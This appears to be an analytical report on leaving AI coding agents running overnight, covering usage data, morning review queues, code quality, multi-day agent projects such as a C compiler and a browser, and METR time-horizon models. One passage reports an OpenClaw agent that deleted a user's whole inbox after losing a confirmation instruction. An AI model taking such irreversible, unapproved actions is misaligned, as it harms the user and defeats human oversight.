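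"Cadences" measures shares of conversations, which can't be converted into agent hours. A weekend fall from 65% to 50% in the share for work and study would mean 23% fewer of those conversations if the total number of conversations stayed the same, and 62% fewer if the total halved. Each conversation also counts once however long it runs, so a task that someone started on Friday afternoon and left running until Monday would barely affect the figures.

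OpenAI made a more direct claim about night work in a statement of March 30, 2026, quoted in *OpenAI Codex usage data shows developers delegating complex tasks*: "Developers are getting work done, even while they sleep." The company said that developers give Codex long, hard tasks at the end of the day, such as planning a system's design or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The statement doesn't include figures for how many developers do this or how long the tasks run.

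The Codex study suggests that running agents around the clock was still far from typical in June, at least among OpenAI's own staff. Johnston and colleagues assign each turn to the day it begins, so a task started before going home counts in full towards that day's total. The median employee's total was 2.5 hours, so even if that employee had left all their work until 17:00, their agents would have finished by 19:30. Scheduled jobs and pauses of over 30 minutes could make the finish later, but the study found that the typical employee hadn't moved to round-the-clock use.

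Much of the work that companies give to agents could wait until night. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users and surveyed the builders of 86 more systems. In 15 of the 20 cases, the agent could work while its user did something else, and some systems processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The other five, including voice agents, had to respond at once. In the survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit.

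But work that can wait until night may take only a few minutes once it starts. In the same survey, 68% of systems took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. An agent that takes 30 seconds per step would take 10 steps in five minutes. A company could still keep agents running all night with a queue of separate requests, such as the insurance approvals that one of the agents prepares for doctors, and have people check the results in the morning. Pan and colleagues collected their data from April to November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and regard the results as evidence of how teams work, not precise estimates of how common each practice is.

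### Unused freedom or a need for direction

Anthropic interprets its data as a sign of "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more independence than people give them. It says this partly because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements also played a part. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn at the time lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. If an agent can do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, the gap between the figures isn't evidence that it could handle more independence.

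The difference between OpenAI's staff and other users is better evidence that many outside companies could run agents for longer. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, people would use the same model in similar ways everywhere. Outside companies may lack suitable ways to review the work, or may not have connected their agents to the right files. But OpenAI's employees also have unusual jobs and don't pay for what they use, which may explain part of the difference.

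Other figures suggest that the work needs frequent direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, with Claude taking around 10 actions in each. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity, so the sample omits the sessions that need the least human direction.

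In OpenAI's research organisation, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been optional, but someone who left ten such tasks running overnight could reasonably expect several to stop or go wrong before morning, even if all ten would have succeeded with help.

How much direction an agent needs also depends on who gives it. Claude took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert in the subject, compared with 5 for a novice. Anthropic found the same gap within every kind of work. Better instructions may therefore allow longer runs without any change to the agent or its permissions.

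The need for direction seems the better explanation for the typical user. The median OpenAI employee had unlimited use and an employer that encouraged it, yet had no agent running for more than five hours of the working day. Permission to run agents at night would not have filled those hours. The employee probably had too little work defined well enough to hand over. Large requests are becoming more common. In May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, up from 2.1% in December. In August, OpenAI was also testing a mode in which Codex creates follow-up tasks for itself and continues until someone puts it to sleep, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026).

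Heavy users' agent use probably grew more because people learned to give agents independence they could already handle than because the work changed, although the agents also improved. OpenAI's research organisation went from less than one agent-workday per human workday to 3.1 in about three months, and the research itself is unlikely to have changed that quickly.

To separate the two explanations, the companies would need to publish agent hours by local time of day, including scheduled and non-interactive runs, along with why the agent stopped each time and how long it waited. They would also need to record what the person did next, because the wait was unnecessary if people returning in the morning mostly tell the agent to continue, but necessary if they mostly correct it or choose a different approach.

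A company could get a clearer answer by running an experiment on several hundred tasks that its developers leave with agents at 17:00, randomly divided into two groups. In one group, agents would stop at the first question. In the other, they would make their best guess, write it down and continue, within the same safety limits. If the second group produced more accepted work by the end of the next day for the same amount of review time, the developers had been giving their agents too little freedom. If the developers rejected most of the extra work, stopping at the first question was the better policy.

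## Coding agents left overnight and the review queue in the morning

Some companies already leave tasks with agents at the end of the working day. At Canva, an Australian design-software company, engineers write instructions that agents turn into code overnight, according to *Canva CTO reveals AI agents write code overnight while engineers sleep* (Poughia, 2026). In an interview published by Business Insider on February 15, 2026, Canva's chief technology officer, Brendan Humphreys, said that senior engineers' jobs have become "largely review", and that these engineers steer the agents and take responsibility for the final product. gu-log's *Canva's CTO* summarises the same interview.

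Every day before 17:00, an engineer writes a specification for each task, covering what the code should do and which tests it must pass. The agents work through the night and open pull requests as they finish. From 9:00, the engineer reads the results, merges the good ones, sends back the rest and starts preparing the next evening's tasks. OpenAI has described developers using Codex in much the same way. Canva seems to want its engineers to do more of this. According to Capital Brief, the company grades them on a seven-level scale of AI skill, with "running a team of agents autonomously 24/7" at the top. But an executive's description of the routine isn't enough to tell how much of the overnight code is worth merging.

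McKinsey's *Rewiring software delivery for the agentic era* calls the routine a "24-hour sprint". McKinsey says multiple companies are seeing productivity rise three- to fivefold with teams 60% smaller, but it does not name the companies or explain how they measured productivity.

If productivity means output per person, a team at 40% of its old size produces 1.2 to 2 times as much as before. If it means the team's total output, each remaining person produces 7.5 to 12.5 times as much. The first reading is easier to believe, since a team that shrank by 60% and kept up its old output would already show a 2.5-fold gain per person. On either reading, the figure isn't an estimate of what the night hours are worth, because McKinsey attributes the gain to a whole reorganisation, including fewer handoffs between people.

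### Forty changes every morning

Suppose five agents each finish a change every two hours. Between 17:00 and 9:00 they finish 40 changes. At 15 minutes per change, one engineer needs 10 hours to review them, but the working day is 8 hours. The table shows the queue over a week in which the agents start on Monday evening and work only on weeknights.

| Day | Changes waiting at 9:00 | Reviewed by 17:00 | Left over |
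|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Wednesday | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Thursday | 56 | 32 | 24 |
| Friday | 64 | 32 | 32 |

By Friday evening the backlog is a full day's work. If the engineer reviews the oldest changes first, only 8 of Friday morning's 40 get a review that day. The other 32 wait until Monday, when there is no new batch and the engineer has just enough time to clear them before the agents start again. The agents produce 160 changes over the four nights, which equals the cap of 40/r for one reviewer who spends a quarter of an hour on each change.

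Running the agents over the weekend ends that balance. They add 160 changes between Friday evening and Monday morning, so the engineer comes back to 192, or six working days of review. The backlog then grows by 160 every week.

Even without weekend work, the engineer has no time for anything but review. Somebody also has to write 40 specifications before each night, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at five minutes each. An engineer with only half the day for review clears 16 changes a day and has 96 waiting by Friday evening. Changes get harder to merge as they wait, because colleagues keep altering the code they were based on.

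To clear each batch on the day it arrives, the engineer must cut the average review to 12 minutes or the nightly batch to 32 changes. The next table compares some ways of doing this. It assumes that opening a change and working out its purpose takes 5 of the 15 minutes, whatever the size of the change, and that thorough testing beforehand saves 5 minutes.

| Overnight routine | Changes per night | Minutes per review | Daily review time | Left on Friday evening |
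|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents, as above | 40 | 15 | 10 hours | 32 |
| Three agents | 24 | 15 | 6 hours | 0 |
| Five agents, changes twice as large | 20 | 25 | 8 hours 20 minutes | about 3 |
| Five agents, a quarter of the night spent on testing and fixes | 30 | 10 | 5 hours | 0 |

In theory, larger changes get the most work through review, because 20 double-sized changes contain as much work as 40 ordinary ones. *Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026), a pull-request analysis by a co-founder of Greptile, which sells AI code review, offers some support for this. Changes of 50 to 199 lines averaged 1.91 rounds of review and changes of 200 to 499 lines averaged 2.38, so the rounds grew much more slowly than the code. But a fault in one half of a large change also holds up the other half. If one in ten ordinary changes has to go back, 19% of double-sized ones do.

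CircleCI runs automated tests and builds for software teams. The second-quarter edition of its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) attributes review backlogs and complicated failures to large, untrusted changes. It advises teams to have agents make one limited change, run the relevant tests, fix what fails and open the pull request while the change is still small. The median team on CircleCI runs its checks 3.9 times on a side branch (a separate line of work for a change) for every run on the main code, compared with 1.3 times for the 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs.

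Testing the code before the morning review seems like the best use of the night, since the agents have more time to spare than the engineer. Another AI system can also review the code overnight. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the median wait for an automated review was between 1 and 5 minutes. An agent that finishes at 3:00 a.m. could have comments by 3:05 and correct its work before anyone arrives.

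### How much of the extra code gets through

The best evidence that people limit the output of coding agents is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study compared the later activity of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, supervised agents and agents that work alone made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases. Adding the agents that work alone raised the gain in commits from 140% to 180%, or about 17% more commits than with the earlier tools.

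Their model puts the same kind of cap on agents' work as 40/r does. When the work needs review, the usable amount is min(a, φh), where a is the agent's output, h is the hours people spend reviewing and φ is the amount they can review per hour.

The model also covers stages such as combining changes into a release, where more code helps a little even if people put in no more effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work. At that value, multiplying the code by A multiplies the next stage's output by (θA⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ is the percentage gain in output from 1% more code. Running agents 24 hours a day instead of 8 might triple the code. If θ is 0.5, that would raise output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

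These results come mostly from public projects and don't separate night work from day work, and factors other than review can delay a release. Even so, they make it seem unlikely that tripling an agent's hours would triple what a company ships.

CircleCI's data point the same way. In its annual report, published in February, the company found that the median team ran 15% more automated workflows on side branches than a year earlier, but 7% fewer on the main branch. The top 10% of teams ran almost 50% more on side branches and about the same number on the main one. In the second quarter, the median team's main-branch activity was flat, a slight improvement. The top 5% of teams increased theirs by 26%, though Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, questions whether this shows that one team in twenty is benefiting from AI. CircleCI counts test and build runs, which aren't the same as finished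 changes, and it sells a remedy for the bottleneck it describes.

The *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* from LinearB, which sells software for managing engineering teams, covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. A quarter of agents' pull requests waited more than 1,055 minutes (17.6 hours) for a review to start. The same 75th-percentile wait was 201 minutes (3.4 hours) for changes that people wrote without AI.

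Night work alone could produce much of that gap. A change that an agent opens at 17:00 has waited 960 minutes by 9:00, even if the engineer reviews it first thing. LinearB's percentiles don't separate night-time changes from daytime ones, so we can't tell from them how much of the wait is due to reluctance. There is some reluctance, since the engineering leaders LinearB surveyed often distrusted AI code or found that it lacked context. Reviews of agents' changes also took longer once they began, at 382 minutes compared with 252. LinearB says on its download page that AI pull requests are "reviewed 2x faster once picked up", but the report's figures for agents contradict this.

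Teams merged 32.7% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of those written by hand. At that rate, they would merge 13 of a night's 40 changes, and reviewers would spend 46 minutes per merged change if rejected changes took as long to read as accepted ones. LinearB says companies often give agents low-priority tasks, and many of the resulting changes have no owner responsible for getting them merged.

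Ownership may explain why other companies do so much better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer, and found that changes labelled as AI-written merged about as often as the rest. An engineer who writes a specification at 17:00 and opens the result at 9:00 is a natural owner too. But if that engineer misunderstood the requirement when writing the specification, they will probably still misunderstand it when reviewing the result. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the only person to examine an agent's pull request is most often the one who started the agent.

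Human review did not keep up with the volume of code at the company studied by He and colleagues. By April 2026 it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying the shares without human review by the growth in volume suggests that the number of such changes rose about ninefold, to roughly the company's entire output in early 2025. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes. The median reviewer still wrote comments on only about three changes a month.

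The company, which set no limit on its spending on AI tools, ran short of review capacity during the day even with little night work. Activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total, compared with the 76% that would fall outside a 40-hour schedule if activity were spread evenly over the week. More agent hours at night would have made the shortage worse.

Most studies of review by time of day predate agents. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) found that the median wait for a first response was under a day, and under 8 hours in most of the projects it covered. *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (2023) cites earlier findings that changes sent close to a weekend get slower responses. CircleCI (2020) recorded 70% less activity at weekends, 11% less on Fridays and 9% less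 on Mondays. If reviewers keep similar habits now, Friday morning is the worst time of the week for a large batch to arrive, because whatever they don't finish that day waits until Monday.

### Whether the overnight code is good enough

If agents' code were reliable, reviewers could check less of it and the queue would shrink. Gupta found that agents' code was not noticeably worse than people's, despite expecting it to be. In April 2026, 27.6% of the merged pull requests that Greptile had reviewed showed signs of being written entirely by an agent, up from 0.86% in February 2025. The table compares pull requests from several agents with those that showed no such signs. A revert is a later change that undoes an earlier one.

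| Author | Reverts per 1,000 merged changes | Reworked by someone else within 7 days | Average rounds of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.19 | 5.7% | 2.46 |
| Claude | 1.80 | 8.1% | 2.19 |
| People | 2.72 | 10.0% | 2.21 |
| Cursor's background agents | 3.41 | 8.8% | 2.46 |
| Devin | 3.50 | 13.5% | 2.11 |

Gupta checked whether developers were giving agents only the small jobs. Among developers who submitted both AI-written and human-written changes, the AI-written ones were about 20% longer, with a median of 171 lines against 143. But size is a poor guide to risk, and Gupta suspects that people still write the most delicate changes themselves. Many of the "human" changes probably contain AI-written code as well.

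Despite its title, the analysis isn't about night work. Gupta identified agents' changes mostly by a line that tools such as Claude add to a pull request, or by the branch name. Those signs appear whether or not a developer was watching the agent, and the data don't include the time of day. Greptile also has a commercial interest in companies merging more AI code and paying for automated review.

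A deeper problem with using revert rates to argue for less review is that they cover only changes that a person or an automated reviewer had already approved. At Claude's rate, a team merging 160 changes a week would see one revert every three and a half weeks, so it could loosen its reviews for months before it saw a change in reverts. The company that He and colleagues studied provides more useful evidence, because human review did become thinner there and reverts stayed flat. But the researchers point out that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems.

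Some faults last longer than a week. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) cites a study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems found by automated code analysis were still present in the latest version of the projects. It also cites a finding that people change agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it. Evidence on review effort is mixed too. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, while He and colleagues found no difference. An 11.8% increase would add over an hour to the 10 hours of review in the example.

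Agents also differ in the kinds of mistake they make. Per line of code, Greptile flagged Claude's changes 1.75 times as often as people's for missing checks that keep one customer's data separate from another's. It flagged changes by Cursor's background agents 3.45 times as often as people's for wasteful database queries. A morning reviewer could therefore focus on the mistakes a particular agent tends to make and leave more of the rest to tests.

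Many public projects have no review queue because people rarely check agents' pull requests before merging them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Merged requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent pull requests with any recorded review, AI systems alone reviewed 57.6% and people alone reviewed 8.1%. Owners of small projects may be right to merge this way, but their practice is weak evidence about software that a bank or hospital depends on.

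Very high output can also reach a major company's main code. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex code would take an engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the core contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 included merged work that would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since nobody would write the same code by hand.

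### One gate each morning

A company can let agents work without approval until morning and require approval before anything merges. With approvals 24 hours apart, an agent works 120 hours a week (see the earlier table). This recovers 80 of the 128 hours a week it would lose to constant approval (63%), or all 128 if Friday's tasks keep it busy until Monday.

Running agents overnight increases accepted work by less than it increases agent hours. If the five agents also work during the day, finishing 20 changes, and the engineer can still review 32, the night can add only 12 useful changes. Over a five-day week, accepted output rises from 100 changes to 160, or by 60%, although the agents' hours have tripled. Those 12 changes take 24 of the 80 agent hours available each night. The other 56 could go to slow tests, automated review or second attempts at the hardest tasks, which would make the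 morning's review easier without lengthening the queue.

Waiting until morning for review delays a single urgent task very little. If an engineer specifies a 12-hour job at 17:00 on Monday, an agent running overnight has it ready for review at 9:00 on Tuesday, 28 hours sooner than if the agent needed constant approval and could work only in office hours.

That advantage shrinks if the change has to go back to the agent for corrections. In Gupta's data, half of all changes merge after one round of review, but about a tenth need four or more. If the engineer reviews only in the morning, a change that needs four rounds and arrives on Tuesday merges on Friday. It's better to send corrections back straight away, let the agent make them during the day and look again in the afternoon. Small corrections then don't have to wait overnight, even if the engineer still reviews new work only in the morning.

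Leaving a coding agent running overnight is safe only if everything it does is easy to undo. A pull request can simply be closed, since the main code doesn't change until somebody merges it, but deleting data, sending messages and releasing software to customers are hard to undo. Fortune (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted its owner's entire inbox after losing an instruction to ask for confirmation. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. A written instruction to wait until morning is therefore not enough, and the agent shouldn't have permissions overnight for actions that are hard to undo.

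The best overnight tasks are independent and easy to test, such as repairing failing tests, updating software libraries or making the same small edit in many places. Tasks with vague requirements are a poor fit because the agent can't ask the engineer to clarify them. Old code may also be a poor fit. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in newer projects but by only 12% in projects from before 2022, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

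Tasks that build on one another are riskier still. Suppose each agent makes eight changes a night, and each change has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the changes are independent, the five agents produce 36 good ones on average. If each agent's changes form a chain, in which one mistake spoils every later change, they produce about 26. An engineer who wants to leave a chain running all night needs tests that catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

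## Software built over days with little supervision

In early 2026, two companies each left groups of coding agents working on a single large program for a week or more without stopping for human approval. At Anthropic, the agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. At Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, they wrote a web browser. Both programs partly work. The agents' progress depended heavily on automatic tests.

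### A C compiler in two weeks

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the C language from scratch, without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. They read 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) and wrote 140 million.

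If all 16 agents ran nonstop, they worked 5,376 agent hours at about $3.70 an hour, and the average session lasted about 2.7 hours. Each agent wrote about 7 tokens a second, far slower than a model writing without pause, so the agents probably spent much of the time waiting for tests and builds like the ones Blahunka timed.

The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, as well as several widely used databases. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it can't yet replace GCC, the standard free compiler. The programs it builds run less efficiently than those GCC builds with every optimisation switched off. One piece of Linux's start-up code has to fit in 32 kilobytes, and the version the agents' compiler produced took up more than 60, so the project uses GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded,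 because new features and fixes often broke things that already worked.

Carlini didn't approve the agents' steps, but he did a lot of other work, including finding test suites, writing scripts to check the results, watching for mistakes and adding new tests to catch them. The "Almost" in the headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is therefore accurate. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates writing code.

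### A web browser in a week

The browser project was much larger. Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working at once, using trillions of tokens and writing over a million lines of code. According to Fortune (2026), the run lasted a week without interruption or human intervention. At the average price Carlini paid, one trillion tokens would cost about $9 million, though Cursor may have paid far less.

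Cursor's staff worked mainly on how to organise the agents. A single agent had been overwhelmed by the job, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of Cursor's later report. When many agents coordinated through shared files, bottlenecks formed and the agents avoided risky changes, according to Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Cursor then gave the agents fixed roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

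The browser could show real web pages, with visible faults. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reproduces a review by Willison in which Google's homepage looked mostly right, but its buttons lacked their styling, a huge plus sign floated beside one of them and the name on the browser tab was garbled. Feedbagel's *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents* summarises a harsher criticism, that Cursor implied success without enough evidence. Cursor's case would be stronger with a pass rate on a standard set of browser tests, because a million lines of code is only a measure of activity. Carlini gave a pass rate of this kind for the compiler.

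### A stricter test: MirrorCode

In June, Epoch AI and METR introduced MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. Success is much easier to judge here because the rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest of these would take an engineer weeks to months without AI.

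Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Someone could start a run like that at 17:00 and have the finished program by 7:00 the next morning.

MirrorCode's longest reported run lasted 19 days without human involvement and cost $2,600. The run was on one of the largest tasks and presumably failed, since The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of those. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of all tasks. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

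The models may have seen some of the original programs during training, but memorisation doesn't explain all the results. Epoch AI found that the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised.

The table shows how long each project would have taken if its agents had needed constant approval and worked only 40 hours a week. It assumes that the agents ran nonstop for the whole reported period.

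| Project | Running time | Time in office hours only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 8.4 weeks | Works, with gaps |
| Web browser | 1 week | 4.2 weeks | Shows pages, with faults |
| gotree | 14 hours | just under 2 working days | Solved |
| Longest MirrorCode run | 19 days | 11.4 weeks | Presumably failed |

### What kept the agents on course

Each of Carlini's agents worked in a loop that ran without a person:

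1. A new session starts in a clean workspace with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent reads the progress notes.
2. The agent claims a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the system makes the second one choose another.
3. The agent does the work, combines it with the other agents' changes, shares the result and removes its claim.
4. The session ends and the loop starts another.

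The restarts limit how long an agent can pursue a mistaken idea, unless the agent has already written the idea into the code or the notes. For difficult bugs, the notes often listed failed approaches so the next session didn't have to repeat them.

Tests took the place of a human supervisor, and Carlini thought they had to be nearly perfect to keep the agents from solving the wrong problem. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change. The tests also needed a quick version that ran only 1% or 10% of the cases, because agents keep track of time poorly and will run tests for hours if nobody stops them, which could easily use up an overnight run.

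The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each could work on a different failing test. Building the kernel was one big task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this by building most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down. This let different agents work on different bugs again. The agents had plenty of time, but they needed a person to work out how to divide the work.

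Browsers also have large public test suites, which Willison calls the "cheat code" for building one. In a 2026 post on Cursor's experiment, Willison describes a judge agent that runs at the end of each cycle. This is a weaker safeguard than a test suite because the judge is another model, whose opinion can be wrong in the same way as the work. Few software projects have a test as complete as a proof checker in mathematics.

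### How many hours of an unattended run are useful

A simple model shows what happens without such checks. Suppose that serious errors strike at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that an error spoils everything the agent does afterwards until a person returns. The chance that the work is still sound after t hours is e^(−λt). Adding up that chance over a run of T hours gives the average number of useful hours:

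(1 − e^(−λT))/λ

The last column of the table is the total for four weeknights, a weekend and 40 office hours, with errors corrected at once during office hours. It excludes the time needed to find and remove the spoiled work.

| Average time between errors | Useful hours in a 16-hour night | Useful hours in a 64-hour weekend | Useful hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.9 | 4.0 | 60 |
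| 16 hours | 10.1 | 15.7 | 96 |
| 64 hours | 14.2 | 40.5 | 137 |
| No errors | 16 | 64 | 168 |

The average useful time in a run can't exceed 1/λ, the average time to the first error, however long the run lasts. If the agent makes an error every 4 hours on average, the last 48 hours of the weekend add almost no useful time. Running day and night then gives 1.5 times as many useful hours as an office week, compared with 4.2 times if the agent makes no errors.

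Tests and restarts can recover much of the loss. Suppose errors still come every 4 hours on average, but a test every 2 hours catches them all, and the agent discards the last 2 hours of work if the test fails. About 61% of the 2-hour stretches survive, so the night yields 9.7 useful hours instead of 3.9, and the weekend 39 instead of 4. If the test misses one error in ten, the night still yields about 9 hours but the weekend only about 25, so a test that is good enough for one night may be too weak for a weekend.

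### What time horizons say about a night's work

The most widely used evidence on how agents handle longer tasks comes from METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert would take, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

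*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which wrote the compiler. The model's two weeks of work on the compiler don't contradict that estimate, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Fixing hundreds of separate failing tests is closer to that than to one enormous task.

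In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. If an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute a task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does over time. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks.

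Suppose an agent working overnight is four times as fast as a person. A 12-hour horizon corresponds to 3 hours of running, and the average time to a fatal error is 3/ln 2, or 4.3 hours. Without tests or restarts, the agent would do useful work for an average of about 4.2 hours a night. A faster agent would reach its first fatal error sooner, so it would still complete only about 17 hours' worth of human work on average, however long it ran.

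The estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the useful part of the night could be about 2 to 12 hours. When METR (2026) described its expanded task set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

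The time horizons of newer models are even harder to measure. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. In June 2026, it couldn't find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5, though it thought the model was unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. If horizons kept doubling every four months after Opus 4.6 came out in February, they would have reached about 68 hours by December. At four times human speed, that would mean 12 useful hours in a night and 23 in a weekend.

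Those figures apply to well-defined tasks with automatic scoring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's more recent tests, which include longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

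The gap looks even larger on companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and the companies' staff may also give agents harder work than METR does. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch AI's own work.

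### Whether errors come at a constant rate

METR's data don't support a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible model, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−(t/H)^k), where H is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

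The table compares the two assumptions for an agent with a 12-hour horizon that works four times as fast as a person.

| Human time for the task | Agent's running time | Success, constant rate | Success, falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 94% | 86% |
| 12 hours | 3 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 16 hours (a weeknight) | 2.5% | 15% |
| 256 hours | 64 hours (a weekend) | almost 0% | 1% |

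With the falling rate, an unchecked night yields about 5.5 useful hours, compared with 4.2 under the half-life model. An unchecked weekend yields about 8, compared with 4.3, so most of the weekend is still wasted.

OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on. If agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and fail at a constant rate, they should complete about 4% of three-hour tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Many of the failures must come from something other than length, such as a vague request or a kind of work the agent can't do. For example, the agents failed 75% of the time on one kind of complex coding.

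That suggests another reading of Hamilton's result. METR's data show whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. When easy and hard tasks are mixed, the failure rate appears to fall over time even if the risk within each task never changes, because the agent fails early on the tasks it can't do. An agent that has worked well for ten hours may therefore be no safer in the eleventh. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Human time is therefore an uneven measure of risk.

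For overnight work, the choice of task may matter more than the length of the run. Restarting an impossible task at 2:00 won't help, but running several different tasks spreads the risk. If the failure rate does fall during a run, each restart also returns the agent to the riskiest stage. Restarting is still worthwhile when tests can preserve the finished work and the old session is full of confusion.

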